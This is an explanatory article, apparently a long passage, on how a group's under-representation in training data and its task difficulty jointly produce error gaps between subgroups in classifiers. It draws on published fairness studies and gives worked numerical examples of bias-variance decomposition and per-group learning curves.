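# How group under-representation and per-group task difficulty jointly set error gaps between subgroups in classifiers

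## What are an error gap, under-representation and task difficulty?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as chest X-rays into "diseased" and "healthy", or loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay. Many classifiers make more mistakes on one group of people than on another. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) cites an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial image-recognition systems were least accurate for darker-skinned women. One common explanation is that the classifier had few examples of the group to learn from. Another is that the group's cases are harder to classify, however many examples there are. Both can be true of the same group, so we need separate terms to tell them apart.

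### Error, group by group

Most classifiers today learn from examples. A developer collects training data, which consists of cases with known answers (labels), and runs a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match most of the labels. A model can memorise these cases and still do badly on new ones, so the developer then runs it on a separate set of labelled cases, the test data. The error rate is the fraction of test cases the model gets wrong.

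A subgroup is a part of the population that shares an attribute such as sex, age or skin tone. The attribute is not the thing the model predicts: for a program that predicts hair colour from photographs, "blond" is a label and men are a subgroup. Computing the error rate for each subgroup separately (the usual name is disaggregated evaluation) can turn up problems that the overall figure conceals. In this invented example, a model classifies 1,000 people:

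| Subgroup | Test cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| B | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The model's overall error is 6%, but it misclassifies almost one in four members of B. The overall error is an average weighted by subgroup size: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the general rule as R = Σ γ_g R_g, where R_g is the error of group g and γ_g is its share of the population. Because B's weight is only 0.1, a ten-point rise in its error, to 34%, would raise the overall error by just one point.

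Error rates are also harder to measure for small groups. With 24 errors in 100 cases, a 95% confidence interval for B's true error rate runs from about 17% to 33%. Changing the training data doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the number of test cases.

### The error gap

The error gap is the difference between two subgroups' error rates on test data. Some software packages keep the sign of this difference, and others don't. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, subtracts the error rate of the "privileged" group from that of the "unprivileged" one, so a positive number means that the unprivileged group is worse off. Fairlearn, another toolkit, by default subtracts the smallest group value from the largest, so the result is never negative. In the invented example, the signed gap is +20 percentage points for B minus A and −20 for A minus B, while the absolute gap is 20.

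The absolute gap is adequate unless the worse-served group changes. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues trained up to 20 models to detect lung opacity in chest X-rays and pooled their outputs. Women were the worse-served group at first, but their accuracy overtook men's as more models were pooled. The absolute gap fell to a minimum at three models and then rose again. Someone looking only at that gap would see the disparity return but not that men were now the worse-served group.

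The error gap also depends on which mistakes are counted. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. Overall error was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men. But among people who did earn that much, the model missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men. The women's figure has a margin of 6.4 points either way, which is as large as the difference, so this reversal is suggestive at best. Unless otherwise specified, "error gap" means the gap in overall error.

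### Allocation, prevalence and under-representation

A group's *prevalence* is its share of the population, and its *allocation* is its share of the training set. Rolf and colleagues define the terms this way, and *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definitions. Medical writers also use "prevalence" for the proportion of people who have a disease.

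Under-representation means a low allocation relative to either the other groups or the group's prevalence in the population. A group that makes up 10% of both the population and the training set is under-represented by the first measure but not the second. A balanced training set, with the same number of examples from each subgroup, would over-represent that group relative to its prevalence. Women in the Adult data are under-represented by both measures, since they supply 10,771 of 32,561 training records, about a third, but are roughly half of the population.

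Allocation is a share, so it doesn't determine the absolute number of examples. A group with a 5% allocation has 50,000 examples in a set of a million records, while a group with a 50% allocation has only 1,000 in a set of 2,000. Experimenters often vary the allocation while holding the total fixed. Alloula and colleagues, for instance, built 11 training sets of equal size for each attribute, with one subgroup's allocation rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In such a design, each example added for one group replaces one from the other.

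### Three ways to define difficulty

Task difficulty, broadly, is how much a given model errs on a subgroup for reasons other than how many training examples that subgroup has. Researchers have measured it in at least three ways, and the results sometimes differ.

**Irreducible error.** Chen and colleagues use the error that the best possible classifier would still make with the available inputs, which they call noise and statisticians call the Bayes error. Suppose ten loan applicants look identical on every recorded variable, and seven of them go on to repay. The best available prediction for all ten is "will repay", and it is wrong three times. More training examples would not reduce that error; only a further measurement that separates the three from the seven could. Noise therefore depends on the population and on which variables were measured, not on the learning algorithm.

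Task difficulty can differ across groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor generally performs differently on different subgroups. This can happen even when the same rule links inputs to outcomes in every group, because one group may have more borderline cases.

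This definition depends on the best possible classifier, which nobody can observe, so Chen and colleagues could only estimate lower and upper bounds on the noise in the Adult data. A nearest-neighbour method, based on how often similar people have different outcomes, put the noise at 4% to 7% for women and 10% to 19% for men. A second method gave 0.1% to 2.7% for women and 0.1% to 4.0% for men. Men are the harder group under the first method. The second method's results suggest the same, but its ranges overlap, and the two methods give very different estimates of the size of the difference.

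**The gap after balanced training.** Claucich and colleagues train the model on equal numbers of examples from each group and call the group with the higher error the harder one. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, men were harder for a model that predicted whether a person was blond. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, women were slightly harder for the lung-opacity task. This measure is easy to compute, but they acknowledge that if one group's examples vary less, equal numbers may not provide equal information, which makes the comparison uneven. They would prefer to know how often human experts fail on each case, but few datasets record this.

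Bell and Sagun train one model only on group α and another only on group β, with the same number of examples, and test each on its own group. They call the difference between the two accuracies the estimated difficulty disparity. Because each model is trained on only one group, competition between the groups doesn't affect this difference.

An invented example shows how far these can differ. Suppose a disease is present in every man whose blood marker is above 50 and in every woman whose marker is above 60. The marker is between 50 and 60 in 30% of men and 10% of women, with values spread evenly across that range. The classifier uses a single cut-off on the marker and has no information about sex.

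- Separate training puts the cut-off at 50 for men and 60 for women. Both models are perfect, so neither group is harder.
- Training on equal numbers of men and women together puts the cut-off at 50, because each step upward would misclassify three men for every woman it put right. Men then have no errors and women have 10%. Women are harder.
- Irreducible error depends on whether sex counts as an available input. If it does, the best classifier makes no errors on anyone. If it does not, and the population is half men, the best classifier makes the same 10% of errors on women.

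In the last case, Pfohl and colleagues call the model with access to group membership "subgroup Bayes-optimal" and the model without it "population Bayes-optimal". Joint and separate training also produced different error gaps on real images in Bell and Sagun's experiments. Joint training gave the larger gap with one widely used image network and the smaller gap with an older, simpler one.

### Why the model matters

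The second and third definitions both use the errors of trained models, so a different model can give a different answer on the same data. Claucich and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data for two groups of patients. The line that best separates sick from healthy patients was horizontal for men, and they tilted it by up to 45 degrees for women. Tilting the line does not by itself make the sick and the healthy overlap more, so the irreducible error need not change. But they trained with a penalty that favours rules relying on few inputs, and a tilted line needs both inputs, so the training method made women the harder group.

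Bell and Sagun checked for the same dependence in photographs. They took pairs of categories from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, and measured how well a ResNet-18 network could tell each pair apart. It separated flowers from aquatic mammals nearly perfectly but did much worse at separating insects from other invertebrates. They repeated the test with nine other models. Any two models' rankings of the category pairs by difficulty agreed to some extent, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the data, but some models agreed only weakly with each other.

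They also tried to predict difficulty from the data alone, using the distance between the average images of the two categories, but this explained only about 6% of the variation (R² = 0.058). The measure is crude, and a better one might work. The test also used categories rather than groups of people. Still, the result suggests that a group should not be called "hard" without naming the model.

### Two other causes of a gap

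A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the label and a feature that doesn't determine it. It can mislead a model about a group that is neither rare nor hard to classify. Claucich and colleagues avoided one in CelebA by using 4,350 photographs for each combination of sex and hair colour, so that sex did not predict whether a person was blond.

Biased labels are recorded answers that are systematically wrong for one group, whereas difficulty and rarity can both produce a gap even when every label is right. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) uses chest X-rays to illustrate the difference between difficulty and labelling. If doctors diagnose one sex later, the same disease looks different on the image, which can alter difficulty. If hospitals annotate the two sexes under different policies, the labels differ. These effects can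 vary greatly in size. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a model recognised high-earning men than high-earning women in the Adult data. Deleting 80% of the women from the training set moved the difference from 8 points to 9. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners moved it from 8 to 21, about the same as deleting every woman.

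### Rare or common, hard or easy

If we set these causes aside, a group can be rare or common, and hard or easy, which gives four combinations. A group is "rare" if its allocation is low relative to the other groups, and "hard" only in comparison with another group under a stated definition.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Many examples and few intrinsic obstacles; low error expected | High error in spite of many examples, as with men in the Adult data (two thirds of records, higher noise estimates) |
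| **Rare** | Few examples, but error may stay low, as with Hispanic patients in Chen and colleagues' hospital data | Few examples and difficult cases; both factors push error up |

An under-represented group can still have low error. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients made up only 3.4% of the data but had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups, lower than White patients, who made up 70.8%. Different death rates do not obviously explain this, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different errors. Increasing a rare group's share of the data does not always help, either. In one chest X-ray dataset, Alloula and colleagues found that raising the share of patients with support devices in a later round of training did not reduce the model's loss on them,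 even though they made up less than 20% of the initial training data.

In the hospital study, patients recorded as "Other" had the highest error rate and made up 14.8% of the data. They might be hard to predict because the category lumps together very different people, or the model might have had too few of them to learn from, and the error rate alone is not enough to tell which.

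## Why does a rarer or harder group get higher error?

A model can misjudge a person for three reasons. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who would have repaid. The bank may not have recorded what distinguishes this applicant from similar people who default (noise). The model may be too simple to represent the rule that holds for applicants like this one (model bias). Or the training records may have included an unrepresentative handful of similar people, so that a model trained on another year's records would have accepted the applicant (variance). Chen and colleagues showed that the error gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, model bias and variance. Rarity raises a group's error mainly by increasing variance, while difficulty raises it by increasing noise, model bias or both.

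### Noise, model bias and variance

Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new training set of the same size from the same population. The models will agree about some people and disagree about others. Chen and colleagues take their definitions from Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, who compares two predictions for each case. The optimal prediction is the likelier outcome, given everything on record about the case. The main prediction is the one that most of the models make: if 60% of them predict class 1 and 40% predict class 0, it is class 1. Then, for a case x:

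- the noise N(x) is the probability that the actual outcome differs from the optimal prediction;
- the model bias B(x) is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 if they match;
- the variance V(x) is the share of models that depart from the main prediction.

Averaging over the members of a group gives that group's expected error, and subtracting one group from the other gives the gap:

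Error of group a = N_a + B_a + V_a

Gap = |(N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)|

The differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. If one group has five points more noise and the other has five points more variance, the error gap is zero.

For squared error, the usual measure when a model predicts a number, the error is the sum of the three terms. For an error rate, where each prediction is right or wrong (zero-one loss), the noise and variance terms need weights. Of the ten loan applicants who look identical on paper, seven repay, so the optimal prediction is "will repay" and the noise is 0.3. If 80 of 100 trained models predict "will repay" and 20 predict "will default", the main prediction is the optimal one, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.2. The models' average error on these applicants is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. This is less than 0.3 + 0.2 because the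 20 models that predict "will default" are still right about the three applicants who do.

Now reverse the split, so that 80 models predict default and only 20 predict repayment. The main prediction is wrong, the bias is 1, and the average error is 0.62. If all 100 models had predicted default, the error would have been 0.70. Here variance lowers error: with only two classes, any model that departs from a wrong main prediction lands on the right one. Domingos's formula covers both situations:

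Error = c_n N + B + c_v V

The weight c_v is +1 where the main prediction is optimal and −1 where it is not. The weight c_n is 2p − 1, where p is the share of models that make the optimal prediction. The first case, where the main prediction is optimal, gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.38. The second case, where it is not, gives −0.6 × 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.62.

Domingos used this oddity to explain why unstable methods such as decision trees often predict well. It also means that if most models misclassify some members of a group, extra training data that only makes the models' predictions more alike will raise the error on those people, from 0.62 to 0.70 in the example.

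The weights also make the noise term depend on the model. Chen and colleagues note in their supplement that two groups with the same noise can still have different noise terms. Elsewhere they write that noise cancels when comparing two models on the same data. This is exact for squared error but not for error rates, because the two models can differ in how often they make the optimal prediction.

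Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proved that zero-one loss has no "clean" decomposition into bias, variance and noise, meaning one in which the three terms sum to the error, the variance doesn't depend on the labels, and the noise doesn't depend on the predictions. Squared error has one, and so does cross-entropy, the loss that most neural-network classifiers minimise in training. Splitting an error rate into these three terms is still useful for thinking about causes, but the sizes of the terms need careful interpretation.

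### What scarcity does, and what difficulty does

Scarcity acts mainly through variance. Consider the simplest possible learning method: look up the training examples that match an applicant's profile and predict whichever outcome was more common among them. For the profile where 70% repay, the results depend on the number of matching examples like this:

| Matching training examples | Training sets that lead to the worse prediction | Average error |
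|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 38.6% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 33.1% |
| 101 | almost none | 30.0% |

For a group with one example per profile, more examples would remove 12 points of error but not the remaining 30%. Real learning methods do better than this on small groups because they also use people with similar profiles, including members of other groups, but their predictions still vary most where there are few examples.

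The 30% is noise, and a group with more noise is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unrecorded variables. A group may have more noise because more of its cases are borderline, or because useful measurements are missing more often for its members. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studies missing values directly. It separates "aleatoric" discrimination, which is inherent in the data distribution, from "epistemic" discrimination, which comes from choices made in developing the model. When the groups had different patterns of missing values, aleatoric discrimination increased, and methods for making models fairer became much less effective.

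Difficulty can also come from model bias. Suppose a disease affects people whose blood marker is either very high or very low, and the model can apply only one cut-off. It will flag the high-marker cases if they are more common, and miss all the low-marker ones. If low-marker cases make up 2% of men and 12% of women, those are the model's error rates for each group, however many examples it gets. The marker predicts the disease perfectly, so none of this error is noise, and a model with two cut-offs would close the gap.

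Sharing one model between groups can produce bias even when the same type of model, fitted separately, would suit each group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves that, for linear predictors, the bias term grows with the distance between the two groups' own best predictors. The larger group has more influence on the shared model. In the earlier example, men have the invented disease above a marker of 50 and women above 60. With equal numbers of men and women, the best single cut-off is 50 and all the errors are among women. If women outnumbered men by more than three to one, the best cut-off would be 60 and all the errors would be among men. So an unfavourable allocation can raise a group's model bias as well as its variance, and a larger training set with the same allocation would not reduce that bias.

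Chen and colleagues define the optimal prediction using group membership, so those errors count as bias. They would count as noise if the benchmark were the best classifier without access to sex.

Noise also affects variance. Three matching examples lead to the worse prediction in 21.6% of training sets if 70% of applicants with a given profile repay, but in only 2.8% if 90% do. A noisier group therefore needs more examples for stable predictions, so having few examples can raise its error more.

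### Why unequal noise leaves a gap

Suppose the noise is 5% for group A and 15% for group B. The best possible classifier has no bias and no variance, so its error is 5% on A and 15% on B, a gap of ten points. No classifier that uses the same inputs can do better than 15% on B, so equalising the two error rates requires raising the error on A from 5% to at least 15%.

This is the idea behind Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1: if noise differs between groups, no model can have a zero expected gap without additional information, or without more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. The proof takes one line. A zero gap requires

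N_1 − N_0 = (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)

and for the best possible classifier the right-hand side is zero, while the left-hand side is not.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, show how a fairness requirement can add bias. Without one, the best classifier predicts "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is at least one half. If the two groups must have equal false negative rates (the share of true "yes" cases that the model misses), the best classifier generally has a different threshold for each group. For anyone whose probability lies between one half and their group's threshold, it predicts the less likely outcome, which is what Domingos means by bias.

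The proposition has limited practical reach because it makes its comparison with an ideal classifier, which nobody has. Real models have bias and variance that can be reduced, so a developer can often lower B's error, and the gap with it, without raising A's. Chen and colleagues think that giving up accuracy for equality makes sense only when a model is already close to the best possible and no further useful variable can be measured.

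The proposition also assumes that noise differs between groups, without showing that it does in any particular dataset. This assumption is hard to check, as Chen and colleagues' conflicting noise estimates for the Adult data illustrate. A difference in noise also doesn't make an error gap natural or acceptable. If the recorded variables predict the outcome better for one group than for another, recording different variables may shrink the gap.

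Adding bias or variance is also an easy way to make error rates look fair. For example, a model that gives everyone the same answer has equal false negative rates. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the CelebA photographs with a penalty on differences in true positive rates. Stronger penalties narrowed the gap, but accuracy fell for every group, including the worst-served one. The proposition doesn't explain that result, because unequal noise would require lower accuracy only for the group with less noise. The harm to the worst-served group therefore came from the method.

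### Income, intensive care and book reviews

In 2018, Chen and colleagues applied the decomposition to three prediction tasks, using random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) and linear models. Their experiments are still among the clearest illustrations of how the causes differ.

The first task was to predict from the Adult data who earned over $50,000. Men had the higher overall error, but the random forest missed a larger share of the high-earning women. Both can be true because only about 10% of the women were high earners, compared with 30% of the men, so missed high earners add about 4.5 points to women's overall error and about 12 points to men's. False positives, where the model wrongly predicts a high income, were also more common among men (11.1% against 3.3%). Anyone explaining the gap therefore has to decide first which kind of mistake matters.

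Chen and colleagues then varied the size of the training set. As it grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%, so a good part of that gap came from too little data. They fitted a curve to each group's error and extended it to an unlimited training set, where the false negative gap would be about 4 points and the false positive gap about 8. The estimated false positive gap is no smaller than the one the model already had, so by this estimate more data of the same kind would not reduce it. The gaps that remain with unlimited data must come from noise or model bias.

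To find where new variables might help, they looked for types of people with especially large error gaps. Among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. Perhaps the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories could narrow the gap, unlike more records with the same categories.

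In the second task, predicting deaths in intensive care, the largest ethnic group did not have the lowest error, so size alone cannot explain the differences. Difficulty may explain part of the high error for patients recorded as "Other", who had the highest death rate, 18.4%. Hispanic patients, who had the lowest error, had a death rate of 10.3%. If a model predicted survival for everyone, its error rate in each group would equal that group's death rate. The higher death rate therefore allows for more error in the "Other" group, but it doesn't prove that the group has more noise.

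Some of the differences between ethnic groups shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that variance contributed to them. Others seemed more persistent. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error ranged from about 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients in the "Other" group, and Chen and colleagues estimated that more notes would not necessarily help. They recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories instead.

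The third task was to predict readers' ratings of books from the text of 13,244 reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error for these was 0.358, against 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. Ratings of women's books were therefore easier to predict when the numbers were equal, and the original gap was due to the scarcity of their reviews.

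The extended learning curves are less trustworthy than these direct comparisons. For the book reviews, extending the curves to unlimited data gives a mean squared error of about 0.001 for both groups. On a five-point scale, that would mean a review's text determines its rating almost exactly, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with known noise, and found that extending the curves from small samples did not reliably recover the noise. The same caution applies to the 4 and 8 points in the income task.

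### Newer estimates of variance and noise

Variance is the easier of the two to measure, because a developer can simulate new training sets by resampling the existing one (bootstrapping). In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models this way on each of several datasets and calculated "self-consistency", the probability that two of the models agree about a given person. It ranges from about 0.5, where the prediction is effectively a coin toss, to 1, where all the models agree. If the models split 80 to 20 on a loan applicant, it would be about 0.68.

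In the Adult data, predictions were less consistent for men than for women, even though there are twice as many records for men, so group size is not a reliable guide to variance. This is probably because "under $50,000" is a safe prediction for most women, while men include more borderline cases, whose predictions change most easily from one training set to another. In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, nearly a quarter of the predictions were almost as likely to come out one way as the other, but consistency was almost identical across racial groups.

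Cooper and colleagues also found that most of the standard datasets they tested showed only small gaps when averaged over many models. Adult was one of two exceptions. Individual models often had much larger gaps. This can happen because the formula for the expected gap averages over training sets before taking the absolute value. If half of all training sets leave men five points worse off and the other half leave women five points worse off, the expected gap is zero, although every model has a five-point gap. A bank deploys one model, so its customers still face that gap. But a researcher who trains only one model can easily mistake a gap caused by that particular training set for one that would persist across training sets.

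Zietlow and colleagues argue that for large image networks, the gap is almost entirely a difference in variance. These networks fit their training images nearly perfectly, which the researchers take to mean that model bias is close to zero. Most image datasets also give each image a single label, so they record no disagreement that could count as noise. For simpler models, the researchers expect noise and bias to dominate.

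I accept the broad contrast but not the conclusion that bias vanishes. Under Domingos's definition, bias is present whenever most of the trained models make the wrong prediction on a new case. A network can fit every training picture and still make the same mistake on a new one, whichever training set it had. Similarly, giving an ambiguous photograph one label hides the noise without removing it.

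*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents an auditing tool that sorts performance differences between groups into "bias" and "variance", but these terms can also mislead because the tool works from the errors of one trained model. Its "bias" is the average amount by which the model's predictions are too high or too low for a group, and its "variance" is how widely the errors spread around that average. Noise also widens the spread, so a group with high "variance" in this sense may need better measurements rather than more examples.

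Noise is still harder to estimate. Sharma and colleagues use a method that needs only the probability of a positive outcome for each case. If that probability is c, the best prediction is wrong with probability min(c, 1 − c), and a group's noise is the average of these error probabilities over its members. For a group of three people with positive-outcome probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, the noise is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.3.

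The probabilities are hard to obtain. For one image dataset, Sharma and colleagues could average the labels several people gave each picture. For the Adult dataset, they had to estimate the probabilities with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. If such a model fits one group poorly, it tends to give that group's members probabilities too close to one half, so the model's bias looks like noise in the group.

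## When do the two factors add, multiply or cancel?

When a group is both rare and hard, its error gap may equal the sum of what rarity and difficulty would each cause alone, or it may be larger, depending on the kind of difficulty. If the model needs more examples to learn this group's cases than another group's, rarity and difficulty multiply. If some of the group's cases stay hard however many examples the model gets, that difficulty adds to the effect of rarity. If the harder group is also the more common one, the two factors have opposite effects on the gap and can cancel. *Representation Matters*, by Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, proposes a formula that shows why.

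### One learning curve per group

A learning curve gives test error as a function of the number of training examples. It usually drops steeply at first and then flattens out towards a floor. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the part above the floor follows a power law for methods as different as deep neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers. This means that doubling the number of examples always shrinks that part of the error by the same factor. They gave each group its own curve, which depends only on the number of examples from that group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues added a term for the size of the whole training set:

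Error of group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p_g) + τ_g² n^(−q_g) + δ_g

- n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the total from all groups, so the group's allocation is n_g/n.
- σ_g² sets the size of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce.
- p_g sets how quickly they reduce it. If p_g is 0.5, four times as many examples halve this part of the error; if p_g is 1, they cut it to a quarter.
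- τ_g² and q_g do the same for the error that examples from any group can reduce.
- δ_g is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited training data. It consists of the group's irreducible error and any model bias that more data doesn't cure.

Each example from a group counts toward both n_g and n. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 training examples come from a group with σ² = 2 and τ² = 1, and that both exponents are 0.5. Adding 1,000 examples from that group would lower its error by 1.9 percentage points, while adding 1,000 from other groups would lower it by only 0.05.

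At one extreme, τ_g is zero and other groups' examples make no difference, as if each group had its own model. This is the curve that Chen and colleagues used. At the other extreme, σ_g is zero for every group and only the total number of training examples matters. An example is then equally useful whichever group it comes from, so rebalancing the training set doesn't change any group's error. There can still be an error gap in this case, because τ_g² and δ_g may differ between groups.

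Real tasks probably lie in between. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each group and found that both groups' error rates rose, because neither classifier could learn from the other group's examples. We would expect this if τ_g is above zero.

The groups may also benefit unequally from shared data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* analyses a single predictor fitted to two groups. Data from either group can make the predictor more precise, which can help both. But the groups' inputs have different distributions, so the same imprecision can reduce accuracy more for one group than for the other. In the formula, that group would have a larger τ_g².

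The formula applies only above some minimum number of examples per group. At n_g = 0 the first term is infinite, which is impossible for an error rate, so the formula can't describe a group that is missing from the training data.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A training set has 10,000 examples from two groups. Every p is 0.5 and every τ is 0, so each group's error depends only on its own examples. The first group is easy, with σ² = 2 and δ = 0.02. The second group comes in three versions:

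| Second group | Gap at 50% allocation | Gap at 10% allocation | Allocation that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As easy as the first (σ² = 2, δ = 0.02) | 0 | 0.042 | 50% |
| Slow to learn (σ² = 4, δ = 0.02) | 0.028 | 0.105 | 80% |
| High floor (σ² = 2, δ = 0.08) | 0.060 | 0.102 | about 94% |

The first row shows the effect of scarcity alone. With 1,000 examples, the second group's error is 2/√1,000 + 0.02 = 0.083. The first group has the other 9,000 examples and an error of 2/√9,000 + 0.02 = 0.041. The gap is 0.042.

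In the second row, the group has a larger σ². When the groups are equal in size, this difficulty alone produces a gap of 0.028. If the effects of scarcity and difficulty were additive, the gap at a 10% allocation would be 0.042 + 0.028 = 0.070, but it is 0.105.

They multiply in the part of the error above the floor. Scarcity alone makes this part three times as large for the second group as for the first (0.063 against 0.021). Difficulty alone makes it twice as large (0.057 against 0.028). Together they make it six times as large (0.126 against 0.021). In terms of the gap, the excess over the simple sum is

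(σ_hard² − σ_easy²) × (a^(−p) − m^(−p))

where a is the number of examples from the hard group and m is the number it would have in a balanced set. Here that is (4 − 2) × (0.0316 − 0.0141) = 0.035, exactly what the sum was missing. Neither group's examples affect the other's error in this example, so the excess doesn't come from competition between the groups for a shared model. The slow-to-learn group simply loses more from each missing example.

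In the third row, σ² is the same for both groups, so the excess is zero. The gap at a 10% allocation is 0.060 + 0.042 = 0.102.

A developer whose training set contained 10% of either hard group would see almost the same gap, 0.105 for the slow-to-learn group and 0.102 for the group with the high floor. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 40,000 examples, with the same 10% allocation, would halve the first gap to 0.053 but reduce the second only to 0.081. With unlimited data, the first gap would vanish and the second would fall to 0.060.

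### Closing the gap

If the hard group is slow to learn, the gap closes when that group supplies 80% of the examples. Equal error requires 4/√n_hard = 2/√n_easy, so n_hard must be four times n_easy. In general, if only σ² differs, n_hard/n_easy must equal (σ_hard²/σ_easy²)^(1/p). A smaller p raises this ratio. At p = 0.25, the same twofold difference in σ² would require sixteen times as many examples from the hard group as from the easy group.

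With the total fixed at 10,000 examples, raising the hard group's share from 50% to 80% lowers its error from 0.077 to 0.065 but raises the easy group's from 0.048 to 0.065. A developer who can collect more data would do better to keep the 5,000 easy examples and increase the hard ones from 5,000 to 20,000, which gives both groups an error of 0.048.

Extra data cannot bring the hard group's error down to the easy group's 0.048 in the balanced set, because the hard group's error has a floor of 0.08. With the total fixed at 10,000 examples, equalizing the two errors requires giving the hard group about 94% of them. This lowers the hard group's error only from 0.108 to 0.101, while the easy group's more than doubles, from 0.048 to 0.101. Nearly all of the change comes from leveling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off.

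An allocation that equalises the two errors therefore doesn't generally minimise overall error. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues derive a separate formula for the allocation that does.

### When the common group is the hard one

If the slow-to-learn group supplies 80% of a training set, the gap is zero because the easy group's scarcity offsets its advantage. Equal error rates therefore don't show that the groups are equally easy. Balancing that training set would open a gap of 0.028 against the slow-to-learn group.

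The cancellation will more often be partial. If the group with the high floor makes up two thirds of the examples, its error is still 0.050 higher than the other group's, compared with 0.060 higher in a balanced set.

The Adult income data look like an example of this. Men are the larger group but still have the higher overall error, so the extra examples don't make up for whatever makes their incomes harder to predict. Chen and colleagues also estimated noise a third way, using the distance between high and low earners' records. This gave an upper limit on noise of 29% for men and 13% for women, which again suggests that men are the harder group.

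### Groups that learn at different speeds

So far the exponent p has been the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, how they compare changes as the training set grows.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both groups have σ² = 2, but p is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second. With 5,000 examples each, the first group's error is 0.028 above its own floor and the second's is 0.066 above its own. With 50,000 each, these fall to 0.009 and 0.026. The disparity shrinks from 0.038 to 0.017 when measured as a difference, but grows from 2.3 to 3.0 when measured as a ratio.

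*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) applies a looser version of this idea to large language models, without requiring knowledge of how much training data came from each group. It compares how fast the losses on two groups improve and uses the sign of the difference to forecast whether the relative gap will narrow, persist or widen. The paper recommends interpreting that sign only when a significance test supports it, and warns that a large relative gap can be small in absolute terms when losses are low.

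### Fits to five datasets

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, each with two groups:

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 (small photographs) | Air or land | Animals, vehicles |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Malignant or benign | Patients under 55, patients 55 and over |
| Goodreads (book reviews) | The reader's rating | History, fantasy |
| Mooc (online courses) | Whether a student earns a certificate | Up to secondary education, beyond it |
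| Adult (census records) | Income over $50,000 | Women, men |

As Alloula and colleagues point out, every group in these datasets did at least somewhat better as its allocation rose. So σ_g was nonzero for every group, and a group's own examples helped it more than other groups' examples did, which seemed to matter much less. *Striving for data-model efficiency* (Rolf, Packer and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with the same lead author, describes the earlier work as assuming that effects between groups are negligible.

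The individual parameters are less certain than this general pattern. *Representation Matters* reports large standard deviations for them. One reason is that n_g and n rise together when a training set grows with its allocation fixed, so either the σ term or the τ term could explain a fall in error. Only varying the allocation separates them. The floor δ_g is hard to estimate for a different reason, which Chen and colleagues give for their own simpler curve: at practical sample sizes, most of the change in error comes from the first term, and the curve is still some way above its floor.

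It can be hard to tell whether the two factors add or multiply. Over the measured range, a curve with a large σ² and a low floor can look much like one with a smaller σ² and a high floor, but they imply different gains from collecting more data.

### When more data makes things worse

In the formula, an extra training example never raises a group's error. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues found an exception in their own skin-lesion data. The ISIC images come from several studies, and leaving one of them, SONIC, out of the training set raised performance. The formula cannot reproduce this with any positive parameters, because removing images lowers n and never raises n_g.

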